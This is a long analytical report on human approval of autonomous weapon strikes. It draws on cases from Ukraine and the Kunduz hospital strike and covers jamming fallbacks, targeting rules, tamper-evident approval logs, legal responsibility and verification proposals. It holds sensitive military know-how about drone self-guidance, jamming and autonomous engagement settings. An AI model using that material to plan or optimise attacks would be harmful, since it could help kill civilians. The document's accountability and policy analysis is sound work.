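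According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces also leave fibre-optic drones on the ground along Ukrainian supply routes and activate them when a possible target approaches. The fibre lets an operator look at each vehicle before the drone attacks, which is impossible with an ordinary mine. But even with a perfect picture, the operator can be careless or decide to attack a civilian car.

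### Letting the weapon go ahead

If the link works but time is short, a force can use a veto window, in which the weapon fires unless the crew stops it. The crew no longer has to approve each shot at an incoming missile and can concentrate on the doubtful targets. But the weapon will also fire at anything the crew didn't have time to check.

A veto window is a poor safeguard against jamming, because an enemy that cuts the link also prevents the operator from vetoing the attack. The countdown should run only while the weapon receives a signal confirming that the operator can see the target and respond. If that signal stops, the weapon should hold fire.

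When a crew has only a few seconds, it has little chance to use a veto and may need an automatic mode like that of the Phalanx naval gun. Limits set beforehand then have to prevent many of the mistakes an approver would otherwise catch. A captain might let the gun fire for ten minutes, only out to sea, and only at objects that are flying below 100 metres, heading for the ship and moving faster than 200 metres per second. These conditions would exclude an airliner on a normal route, but a friendly jet returning low and fast might meet them, so the captain has to keep friendly aircraft out of the firing area.

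Automating every step except approval may save enough time for a person to still approve each attack. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor drone shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 per cent of the process automated and one click from the operator. The click can be a real decision if the operator has seen what the interceptor is chasing. A Shahed carries no crew, so the operator mainly needs to make sure that the target is a Shahed and that the debris won't fall on anyone.

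A lost link should never cause a weapon to switch to a mode that requires less human approval. Otherwise the enemy could trigger the switch by turning on a jammer, perhaps next to a village. If automatic mode is to be used, someone with the authority to select it has to do so before launch or while the link still works.

### Drones that guide themselves to a chosen target

Ukraine provides the best evidence on jamming because both armies use drones in huge numbers and try to cut each other's links. The Gaze, citing a Reuters report, says jamming has crashed thousands of drones. One response is self-guidance, in which a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last part of the flight.

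NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it by hand, selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and waited for a red flash showing that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. This fits per-action approval, as long as the person who selects the target also has authority to approve the strike.

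Self-guidance seems to make hits much more likely. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reports that self-guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The paper estimates that this reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to praise their products. The study was not a controlled trial, which would need to compare strikes at similar ranges and under similar jamming. CSIS adds that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius". A near miss may be good enough when the target is a truck in a field, but not when the truck is parked beside a house.

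The drones may also do worse against some targets. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that the technology was unfinished and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. In the NPR demonstration, a newer drone followed a moving car, but the car was on a road and nobody was trying to hide it.

Ukrainian forces have nevertheless adopted self-guidance widely. According to Trench Art, it spread among short-range drones from 2025 and among longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Janes' figures don't show in how many of those strikes a person chose the target, so the 10,000 can't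 all be counted as cases of self-guidance or of a machine choosing the target.

Self-guidance weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to give up individual approval. If a person can see and approve the target before the link fails, the drone can finish the attack alone. Self-guidance doesn't help when the jamming begins too far from the target for anyone to see it first. An army then has to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, find another way to strike, leave the target alone or let the drone choose what to attack.

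### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have let drones choose their own targets in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who made the test public in June 2026, told New Scientist that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

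His account is plausible, but the public evidence is limited. It comes from one man in the drone industry, who spoke at a press event about two years after the test. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed his account, and its official position is that it has no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. The crew later sent piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten attacking drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

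Reconnaissance after a strike can show that soldiers are dead, but not whether they were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones found them. No one has published what happened to the drones that hit neither the soldiers nor the truck. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that such an attack is possible, but it shows almost nothing about how well the software distinguished one person from another.

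### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

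Investigators believe that the operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left its software to pick the final target there. They say developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached one because it failed to get round a nearby building.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city held unencrypted images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target it could recognise.

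This is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio at the end, but most of it comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and their article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The code could show what the software was able to attack without proving what it had selected on that flight.

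Calling the drone "fully autonomous" may also overstate how much it decided. If the operators knew where the station's tanks were, their decision was like approving a small group of targets, and the software only had to pick one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues instead, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Both descriptions fit the known facts, but the operators had clearly given up the chance to look again. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building, or seen people sheltering there and turned away.

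Human approval of the final dive might not have saved them, however. The Russian operators had already chosen to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, so they might well have approved the dive too.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing drones that select targets independently in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths by late August.

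### Why approving the mission may be enough

Supporters of mission approval point out that people make many decisions before a weapon flies. Engineers decide what it can recognise, testers judge whether it works, and a commander decides where to send it and what it may attack. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and AI ethicist, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux argues that a trained staff that has planned a lawful attack has already made the judgment needed to launch.

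Under his scheme, operators would need a special qualification, and a more senior commander would have to approve the use of weapons deep in enemy territory. Each plan would set flight paths, attack areas and a maximum time without human contact. Staff would also have to explain why the mission needed such a weapon, for example because the unit expected jamming or had no air support.

The military argument for autonomy is that an enemy can defeat a force that depends on communication links by cutting them. Horowitz considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Suppose 200 drones approach an invasion fleet and jamming cuts the links to 180 of them. If each drone needs approval just before it strikes, only 20 can attack, even though warships on the open sea are among the easier targets for software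 to recognise. The fleet may then land its troops, in which case the approval requirement would also cause deaths.

The US Air Force's planned "collaborative combat aircraft", pilotless jets that fly with crewed fighters, may raise the same problem in the air. Horowitz says a human pilot flying with them will still oversee the use of force. That keeps the approver close and the link short. If jamming cut that link while an enemy bomber was approaching, a jet that could not attack without approval would be little help. Horowitz expects autonomy to work best on "cleaner" battlefields, and the sky far from airline routes is one of the cleanest.

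Deveraux also compares autonomous weapons with the weapons a force would otherwise use. He cites a 2018 American paper for the UN talks, which argued that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be like artillery fired at the same area. If a commander would otherwise shell the whole complex, a drone that attacks only its radio vehicles could kill fewer people. The comparison holds only if the commander would otherwise use artillery. An autonomous weapon may be more dangerous than a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or a strike the next morning.

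### What a commander cannot know at launch

The first argument for approving each action individually is that a commander's knowledge quickly goes out of date. A road that was empty at launch may fill with refugees, and an enemy crew may surrender. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once an enemy has jammed a drone, it can follow only the instructions it received before launch, and it may be impossible to verify afterwards what it detected. He cites the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons in support.

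The problem is much worse in ground combat. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that they won't work at close range among people. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers judge such scenes partly from context and behaviour, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power would let software do the same.

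Ramos's own experience also gives his opponents an argument, because it supports a second check on human judgment at least as strongly as it supports relying on that judgment. In 2009, as an American platoon leader twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all appeared to confirm an approaching enemy. Although he had good information and full authority, his men fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

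In response to worries about ground combat, Deveraux says software could learn the usual signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and a position in enemy-held territory. But a soldier who is wounded or about to surrender may show all three. Deveraux expects the technology to improve and adds that forces don't have to use these weapons against soldiers on foot. He suggests a policy could also exclude wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. On that point, he and Ramos agree more than their conclusions suggest.

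Drones can misidentify even targets that seem distinctive. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, drones search for command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital with its own radios might look much the same. A person viewing a clear image might notice the ambulances, but a commander who had approved "command posts" that morning would not see them.

Armed forces have asked for more human control in such conditions. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This made the missile usable in a war where the enemy lived among civilians, though it doesn't mean autonomous search is wrong everywhere.

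Another objection is moral, and better software would not resolve it. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that even in war a killer must acknowledge the victim as a person. If software selects the victim, nobody has decided that this person should die. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a weapon following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison fits the weapon well enough, but Sparrow is criticizing the people who sent it.

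A stronger reply is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't decide on each death, but someone has decided to attack that trench at that time, knowing roughly who is there. The moral difference between artillery and an autonomous weapon is therefore small when the weapon covers a small area for a few minutes, but large when it roams a district for hours. Approving an attack with a careless click doesn't satisfy Sparrow's demand either.

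### When both sides automate

Small Wars Journal warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield, like the sudden falls in share prices that automated trading can cause. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats that are allowed to return fire without human approval. One boat's software mistakes a flare for a missile launch and fires. The other navy's boats detect real shots and fire back, and dozens more join in before either commander has read the first report. If each shot needed approval, someone would have had a chance to recognize the flare before the first boat fired.

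Supporters of automation can answer that people also start fights by mistake. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner on a human order. A country that keeps slow approval while its rival automates may also fear that it can't respond in time and be tempted to strike first. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, as expecting armies to eventually fight "battles between autonomous drones". If he is right, one side can't prevent the problem by restraint alone.

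A useful compromise is to automate defence against incoming weapons but keep individual approval for attacks on the ships, aircraft or launchers that sent them. If software mistakes a flare for a missile, the ship wastes an interceptor but the other side's crew survives. This makes a false alarm much less likely to start a wider exchange of fire, though an interceptor can still hit an airliner. The drawback is that an enemy launcher may fire again while someone decides whether to destroy it.

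### Matching approval to the target and the link

Horowitz is most persuasive about bombers and jammed air battles, and Ramos about fighting on city streets. One way to use both arguments is to vary human control with the context. The roboticist Noel Sharkey described levels of control ranging from a person selecting every target to a program selecting and attacking targets by itself. A cautious version of his approach makes close human control the default and requires a specific reason for every exception.

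The reason for an exception should cover what the weapon will attack, where it will operate and how it behaves. Defending against missiles justifies more automation than attacking vehicles, and operating in an empty sea justifies more than operating in a port. A weapon that circles for hours, works in a swarm or relies on machine learning needs closer control because its behaviour is harder to predict. If nobody has justified an exception for a particular combination of target, location and behaviour, the default applies.

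The next table applies this approach to the fallbacks. The times are illustrations, and a force would have to test its own.

| Target | Setting | Time to decide | Link | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Open sea, no friendly or civilian aircraft near | Under 10 seconds | Working, on board ship | Automatic mode in a set sector for a set period, with a person watching |
| Missile | Coast with air traffic | About a minute | Working, on board ship | Approve each engagement; open a veto window if too many arrive at once |
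| Warship | Open ocean, no civilian ships in the search area | Hours | Jammed | Mission approval for one class of warship, in a small area and with an early expiry |
| Warship | Busy strait | Minutes | Jammed | Hold fire, unless a person approved that ship and the weapon still has its lock |
| Vehicle | Open country | Minutes | Working | Approve each vehicle or visible group |
| Vehicle | Open country | Under 30 seconds of flight left | Lost after approval | Finish the strike if the lock holds |
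| Vehicle | Open country, recently checked for civilians | Minutes | Jammed before anyone sees the target | Hold fire; a senior commander may grant mission approval in advance for distinctive targets |
| Vehicle | Town | Any | Lost | Break off |
| Person | Any | Any | Working | Approve each engagement from a live picture |
| Person | Any | Any | Lost | Break off, then return or disarm |

The rule for people is stricter than the rule for vehicles because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded in the last few seconds. A force that adopts the stricter rule has to accept that it will sometimes let an enemy soldier escape and then kill someone.

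The hardest case is a vehicle that nobody can see before the jamming starts. Suppose a radar truck on a wooded hillside will guide missiles against a dozen aircraft within the hour, and jamming keeps remotely piloted drones from reaching it. A commander could reasonably send an autonomous drone to attack that type of radar on that hillside for twenty minutes, if recent pictures showed no civilians there. The orders should call this mission approval. The same permission for the whole valley until nightfall would need a much better reason, because the enemy could drive the truck into a farmyard long before the drone found it.

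## Recording approvals, assigning responsibility and checking compliance

A command structure is traceable if an investigator can start from a strike and find out who approved it, who gave that person the authority, and what evidence they had. The investigator should also be able to start from a commander's order and find every strike approved under it.

Suppose a drone destroys a radar truck, and villagers later find a farmer's body nearby. The drone's log shows that it released its weapon under approval 47. Captain A signed that approval using authority that Colonel B had delegated in order 12. The investigator can then check whether the captain went beyond the order, or whether the order allowed strikes that nobody should have approved. If the log, the approval and the order are in three systems with no shared reference numbers, the investigator has to guess which records belong together.

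### What to record

| Field | Example for the radar truck |
|---|---|
| Approver | Captain A, logged in with a personal card and code |
| Authority | Order 12 from Colonel B: vehicles in open country, until Friday |
| What the approver saw | The screen at the moment of decision, the images opened and their ages |
| Software | Versions of the recognition software and target profile; all settings |
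| Terms | This truck only, one small warhead, expires at 14:12 |
| Times | Request 14:02:10, decision 14:04:05, release 14:06:31 |
| Changes or abort | New direction of approach at 14:05; no abort |
| Result | Truck destroyed; one civilian found dead the next day |

The record should include a copy of the screen rather than a link to the target database, because staff keep updating the database. An investigator who opens the database a month later may find a warning that the captain never saw. The record should also include the settings, because one of them may determine whether the drone can fire without approval.

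The clocks have to agree. If the drone's clock runs three minutes slow, its log will suggest that it fired before the captain approved.

The unit should also keep requests that approvers refused or left to expire, since nobody can calculate a refusal rate from approvals alone. Software can collect most of this, so the crew would only have to type the reason for the decision and the result.

### Signatures and chained hashes

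After a bad strike, someone may be tempted to change the record. A digital signature makes this harder to do undetected. The captain's card holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the record. Only that key can produce the code, but anyone with the matching public key can check it against the record. If somebody later changes a recorded time from 14:04 to 14:01, the check fails.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and with a sound function, constructing a second file with the same code is impractical. In a chained log, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone alters record 47, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 48. Correcting record 48 changes its own hash, which breaks the match with record 49, and so on to the end of the log.

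A person who controls the whole log and the keys that sign it could still alter records and recalculate all the hashes. The unit should therefore send its latest hash every hour or so to an office outside its chain of command. A forger could then safely rewrite only the records made since the last hash was sent.

A chain of signed approval records can't show that the records were accurate when they were made. If the software labels a clinic as a barracks, the chain preserves the mistake. A valid signature shows that someone used an officer's card and code, but not that the officer looked at the target. The chain also stays intact if nobody records a strike, so auditors need to compare the number of approvals with the number of weapons used.

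A signature also cannot establish that the approver had legal authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue that present technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the permission. They count autonomous weapons among these agents. If Colonel B lost command on Tuesday and signed order 12 on Wednesday, the signature would still pass every technical check.

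### What a court would want to know

A person who approves an unlawful strike can be criminally liable for it, but an honest mistake is seldom a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A recording of the approver's screen can therefore help the prosecution or the defence. It may show that a red cross was visible on the roof, or that the picture was too dark for anyone to see one.

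Command responsibility covers superiors who failed to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by their forces, suppress them where necessary and report them. Under Article 86, superiors can be liable if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute extends liability to a military commander who "should have known". The difference matters most for a commander who never asked for reports, because failing to look for information may be enough under Article 28, while Article 86 requires the prosecution to point to information that was available to the commander.

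Auditors can use approval records to check how often approvers accept false targets. If they tell a commander that her approvers accept nearly every one, she can't later say that she had no warning. A cynical commander might avoid commissioning an audit to keep that excuse, so armed forces should make audits mandatory.

Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state can therefore owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual committed a crime, although victims often have no court in which to claim it.

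### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control or foresee. The programmers of a learning weapon can't foresee everything it will do, and may have warned the buyer about that. The commander who sends it doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense. If the weapon kills surrendering soldiers, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible, so Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

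There is a similar gap in the law. Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, but a weapon is not legally a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal.

A commander who knows that a drone can't tell soldiers from farmers and sends it to a village anyway is responsible in much the same way as one who fires wildly inaccurate rockets at the village. A gap in responsibility appears when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still attacked the wrong people. This also happens with ordinary weapons, for example when a bomb's steering fin jams. But it would probably happen more often with autonomous weapons, because the machine's choice of target is an extra step that can go wrong without anyone being at fault.

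Human approval of each action closes part of the responsibility gap, because a named person has chosen the target. It closes most of the gap when that person had good evidence, enough time and real freedom to refuse, but little of it when the fault occurred before the approval. For example, if software merged two vehicles into one on the screen, the approver did not choose to hit the second vehicle.

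*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would close the gap by placing strict duties on people. A commander would have to hold fire unless able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An operator would have to refuse to use a system that doesn't give positive control over target selection. Neither could escape responsibility by citing the system's technical limits. This is fair to an operator who knowingly used a defective system, but not to one whose screen looked normal while the software was failing.

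### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship destroyed the main building of a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its human crew fired only after a controller on the ground cleared them to. The case shows how much investigators can learn when a human approved the attack and there are good recordings.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) draws on the gunship's video and audio to reconstruct the attack almost minute by minute. The intended target was an Afghan government compound, which the Americans believed the Taliban held. When the crew entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an empty field, because the aircraft had moved away from a threat on the ground and the sensors had become less precise. The crew looked for a likely building nearby and found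 the hospital, about 300 metres from the field.

The crew asked whether the large complex they saw was the target. The controller consulted the ground commander, who consulted the Afghans, and then confirmed that it was. But neither the controller nor the commander could see the building, and the crew had not read out its coordinates. The crew later moved overhead, entered the original coordinates again and found the real target. They asked for a description to determine which building was correct. The answer was vague enough to fit the hospital, and they again took the hospital to be the target.

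One crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague". The controller then passed the ground commander's initials to show who had authorised the attack. The crew asked which rule allowed the attack and was told "collective self-defense", but the investigators found that this rule did not cover it. After watching the hospital for 68 minutes, the crew opened fire at 2.08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds in half an hour.

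Hospital staff began calling American officials at 2.19, but the attack didn't stop until 2.38. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the messages passed through several levels of command before the ground commander understood which building the gunship was hitting. The military's no-strike list included the hospital, but the crew couldn't readily access it during the flight. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42.

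The procedure established who approved the strike, under what authority and on what legal basis, but the approver and the crew had different buildings in mind. The location of the building in the gunship's sights was not sent back to someone who could compare it with the approved target and the no-strike list. CENTCOM (2016) reported that aircraft began carrying the list on board after the strike.

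### Who answered for it

The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, for the hospital attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), it suspended one officer from command and sent that officer out of Afghanistan, sent six people to counselling, issued seven letters of reprimand and ordered two people to retrain. In an account released a day later, CENTCOM said that commanders sent five people out of the country and had boards review whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification.

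Nobody faced criminal charges. The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. CENTCOM said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

Human Rights Watch's *Pentagon Hospital Attack Report Falls Short* (2016) disputes this reasoning. It argues that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, and that the army had court-martialled an officer in 2013 over reckless orders that led to two civilian deaths. It also objects that field commanders, not independent prosecutors, decided whether to bring charges. *Kunduz*, a JusticeInfo article, explains that there is disagreement over how far recklessness counts under the Rome Statute. Human Rights Watch's objection to who made the decision is stronger, because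 commanders had an obvious interest in how the case ended.

Doctors Without Borders (2016) asked who in the chain of command was "ultimately responsible" for the deaths, and why nobody had called off the attack. Days after the strike, it had demanded an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, according to The Intercept's *Why Is U.S. Refusing an Independent Investigation* (2015). The commission is a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I, and it needs the consent of the states concerned to investigate.

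Censors also blacked out the names, many of the exact times and the types of ammunition in the published report. Campbell replaced the investigators' recommendations with his own list and rejected several findings as unrelated to the direct cause. Human Rights Watch points out that the public therefore can't tell whether the investigators recommended criminal action. These complaints concern who may see the evidence and who decides what follows from it, so better recordings would not have resolved them.

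### The person whose name is on the approval

A common objection to naming an approver is that the force will blame that person for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a nearby operator can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

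Per-action approval could easily let a force blame only the approver for a mistake that others helped cause. Suppose a commander expects 100 approvals an hour, a supplier has delivered software that confuses lorries with launchers, and an intelligence office has not updated its map for years. If the approver accepts a wrong target, the log contains only that person's name. The force can then discipline the approver without changing the workload, the software or the map.

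The remedy is to record who made the earlier decisions too, including who set the workload, who accepted the software despite its known faults and who last checked the map. One of Campbell's substitute recommendations after Kunduz was that each headquarters accept the risk that came with its power to approve, instead of "retaining the authority and delegating the risk to subordinate units". Likewise, a headquarters that insists on 100 approvals an hour should have to sign a record accepting responsibility for that rate.

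Investigators could also test whether the approver had a fair chance to decide correctly. They could mix the recorded screen in with ordinary cases and show them to ten other qualified approvers under the same time limit. If eight of them approve the strike, the fault probably lies mainly with the system. If only one does, it is more reasonable to hold the original approver responsible. The other approvers must not know which case is under investigation, or they will examine it much more closely than the original approver had reason to.

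Spreading responsibility across several people can make it unclear who should stop an attack. Sixteen people received some penalty for the Kunduz attack, but Doctors Without Borders still had to ask who had been responsible for calling it off. For each stage of a strike, a rule should name one person who can halt it, even if several people share the blame for starting it.

### Measuring whether approvers check

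Auditors can begin with approval times, but an average can hide many short ones. If an approver spends ten seconds on each of 90 requests and ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is 69 seconds. A short time may be harmless if the approver had already been watching the target for twenty minutes. Long observation does not guarantee a sound decision either, as the 68 minutes over Kunduz show. A log of which images the approver opened makes the times easier to interpret.

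Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defences against very fast attacks. An auditor could easily check whether a unit followed this rule, but the unit could follow it without anyone examining a target.

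A refusal rate is of little use to auditors unless they also know how many nominations were wrong. If later checks show that 10 per cent of nominations were wrong and approvers refused only 2 per cent, the approvers caught at most a fifth of the errors. A refusal rate of 10 per cent would not prove that they caught every error, because they might have refused correct nominations and approved wrong ones.

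Overrides should be counted separately. They include a commander approving a strike after an operator has refused it, a crew extending an expired approval, and a switch to automatic mode. Each may have a good reason, but the count can show when a unit is using an emergency exception so often, for example every day, that it has in effect changed the rule.

The most direct way to test approvers is to insert false targets into an exercise and count how many they catch. The test needs more false targets than most people expect. An approver who misses a share p of all errors has a (1 − p)⁶⁰ chance of catching 60 in a row. If p is 5 per cent, that chance is still almost 5 per cent. A perfect score on 60 false targets therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent.

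If approvers catch every false target, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on their miss rate. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 300 false targets without a miss. If they miss one of the 60, the upper limit rises from about 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. If ten approvers share the 60 tests equally, an individual approver's perfect score on six tests can't rule out a miss rate of 39 per cent.

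The calculation is valid only if the false targets resemble the errors approvers will meet in war. A test with sixty lorries under trees would not measure how well approvers catch errors caused by outdated maps. People also check more carefully when they know that an exercise contains traps, so a short test will tend to overstate how well they perform. Mixing a few false targets into many days of routine training would give a better estimate.

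### Certification and the proposed American records

Certification before purchase can find problems while the buyer can still reject the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would fill in a "model card", a standard document that lists the tests performed, the training data, the known failures and the suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. For example, if a drone can send only marked-up images, training the approver will not make the originals available.

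A weapon that requires approval for each action needs its own tests. Testers should send it no approval, an expired approval, an approval for a different target, and one signed by a person without authority. It must not fire in any of these cases. They should also cut its power while it writes to its log. The certificate should include the hash of the tested software, so that a unit can check whether its drones run the same version.

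Software updates make compliance difficult to check. A bill from U.S. Senator Kelly would require new tests after "any significant software update or change in operational environment" for weapons that can engage targets without supervision. The bill doesn't define "significant", and a supplier that changes its software every week would have a strong reason to call most changes minor.

The Senate committee's text, which may not be in the final law, would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelly's bill would also require records of human operators' actions. These are essential for checking approval, because data on how a drone found a truck doesn't show whether anyone approved the strike. The bill calls for records good enough for a review after each engagement, but like its other design requirements, this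 applies only as far as practicable. "Logic" may be hard to record for a neural network because people can't easily read its calculations. Storing the input and the exact software version would at least let engineers run the same decision again.

The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version would include cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired, such as when an approver refused a strike on an ambulance. These reports could reveal a fault before it killed anyone. A House draft includes a similar programme that would take reports from contractors as well as Pentagon staff, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*.

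Kelly's bill, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would let operators raise concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal. This could conflict with using records as evidence, because an operator who expects a near-miss report to lead to a reprimand will probably not write one. A force can keep these uses separate by using near-miss reports only to improve the system, while giving investigators full access to the records of actual strikes.

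The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to test autonomous weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### A sentry gun with a disputed setting

All these checks work only if a force wants to know whether it is keeping its own rule. Checking compliance is harder for other countries, as South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun shows. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the gun to help guard the border with North Korea. It can detect a person, ask for a password and fire a machine gun.

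Researchers at California Polytechnic State University reported in 2008 that a soldier could fire the gun or let it fire in a fully automatic mode. In 2010 a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically at the people or objects it detected. South Korea has kept details of its deployment secret, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct. Inspecting the gun might not help either, because the camera, motor and trigger mechanism would be the same whether or not it could fire automatically.

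Inspecting a weapon's software isn't a promising way to check compliance. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) writes that armed forces would consider it much too intrusive. Even if they allowed an inspection and it found nothing wrong, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a remotely controlled weapon can't attack by itself.

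### Sealed records of each engagement

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking compliance after an attack. The operator's console would record the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", so called because its design would be open to inspection, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command to attack.

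The console would send the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately record when the weapon fired. International inspectors would regularly collect the hashes. If they later had doubts about a strike, they could ask for the original record and recalculate its hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack. The two times would show whether the command came before the shot, and the hash stored on the weapon would show that the weapon had been in contact with that console.

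Altmann suggests that inspectors pick some strikes at random and others because they look suspicious. One warning sign would be a reaction too fast for a person. Another would be a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the known operators could control.

The obvious objection is that a record of an attack may reveal secrets, such as how well a drone's camera works at night, how a unit chooses its targets or which informer pointed out a house. Altmann answers that the hashes reveal nothing by themselves, that the originals stay in national hands, and that inspectors would not see them until the information no longer mattered to the fighting. He expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year.

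That answer works better for tactics than for technology, since the same camera may be in service for twenty years. A state could reduce the problem by sealing each part of the record separately, so that it could reveal the time of approval and the operator's code but withhold the video. It would have to add a long random number to each part before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise try every possible time until one produced the same hash. But inspectors who never see the video can't judge whether it showed the approver anything useful.

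The delay also means states must keep the records. The SGR-A1's recorder reportedly holds up to 60 days of video, so the footage could be gone before an inspector asked for it.

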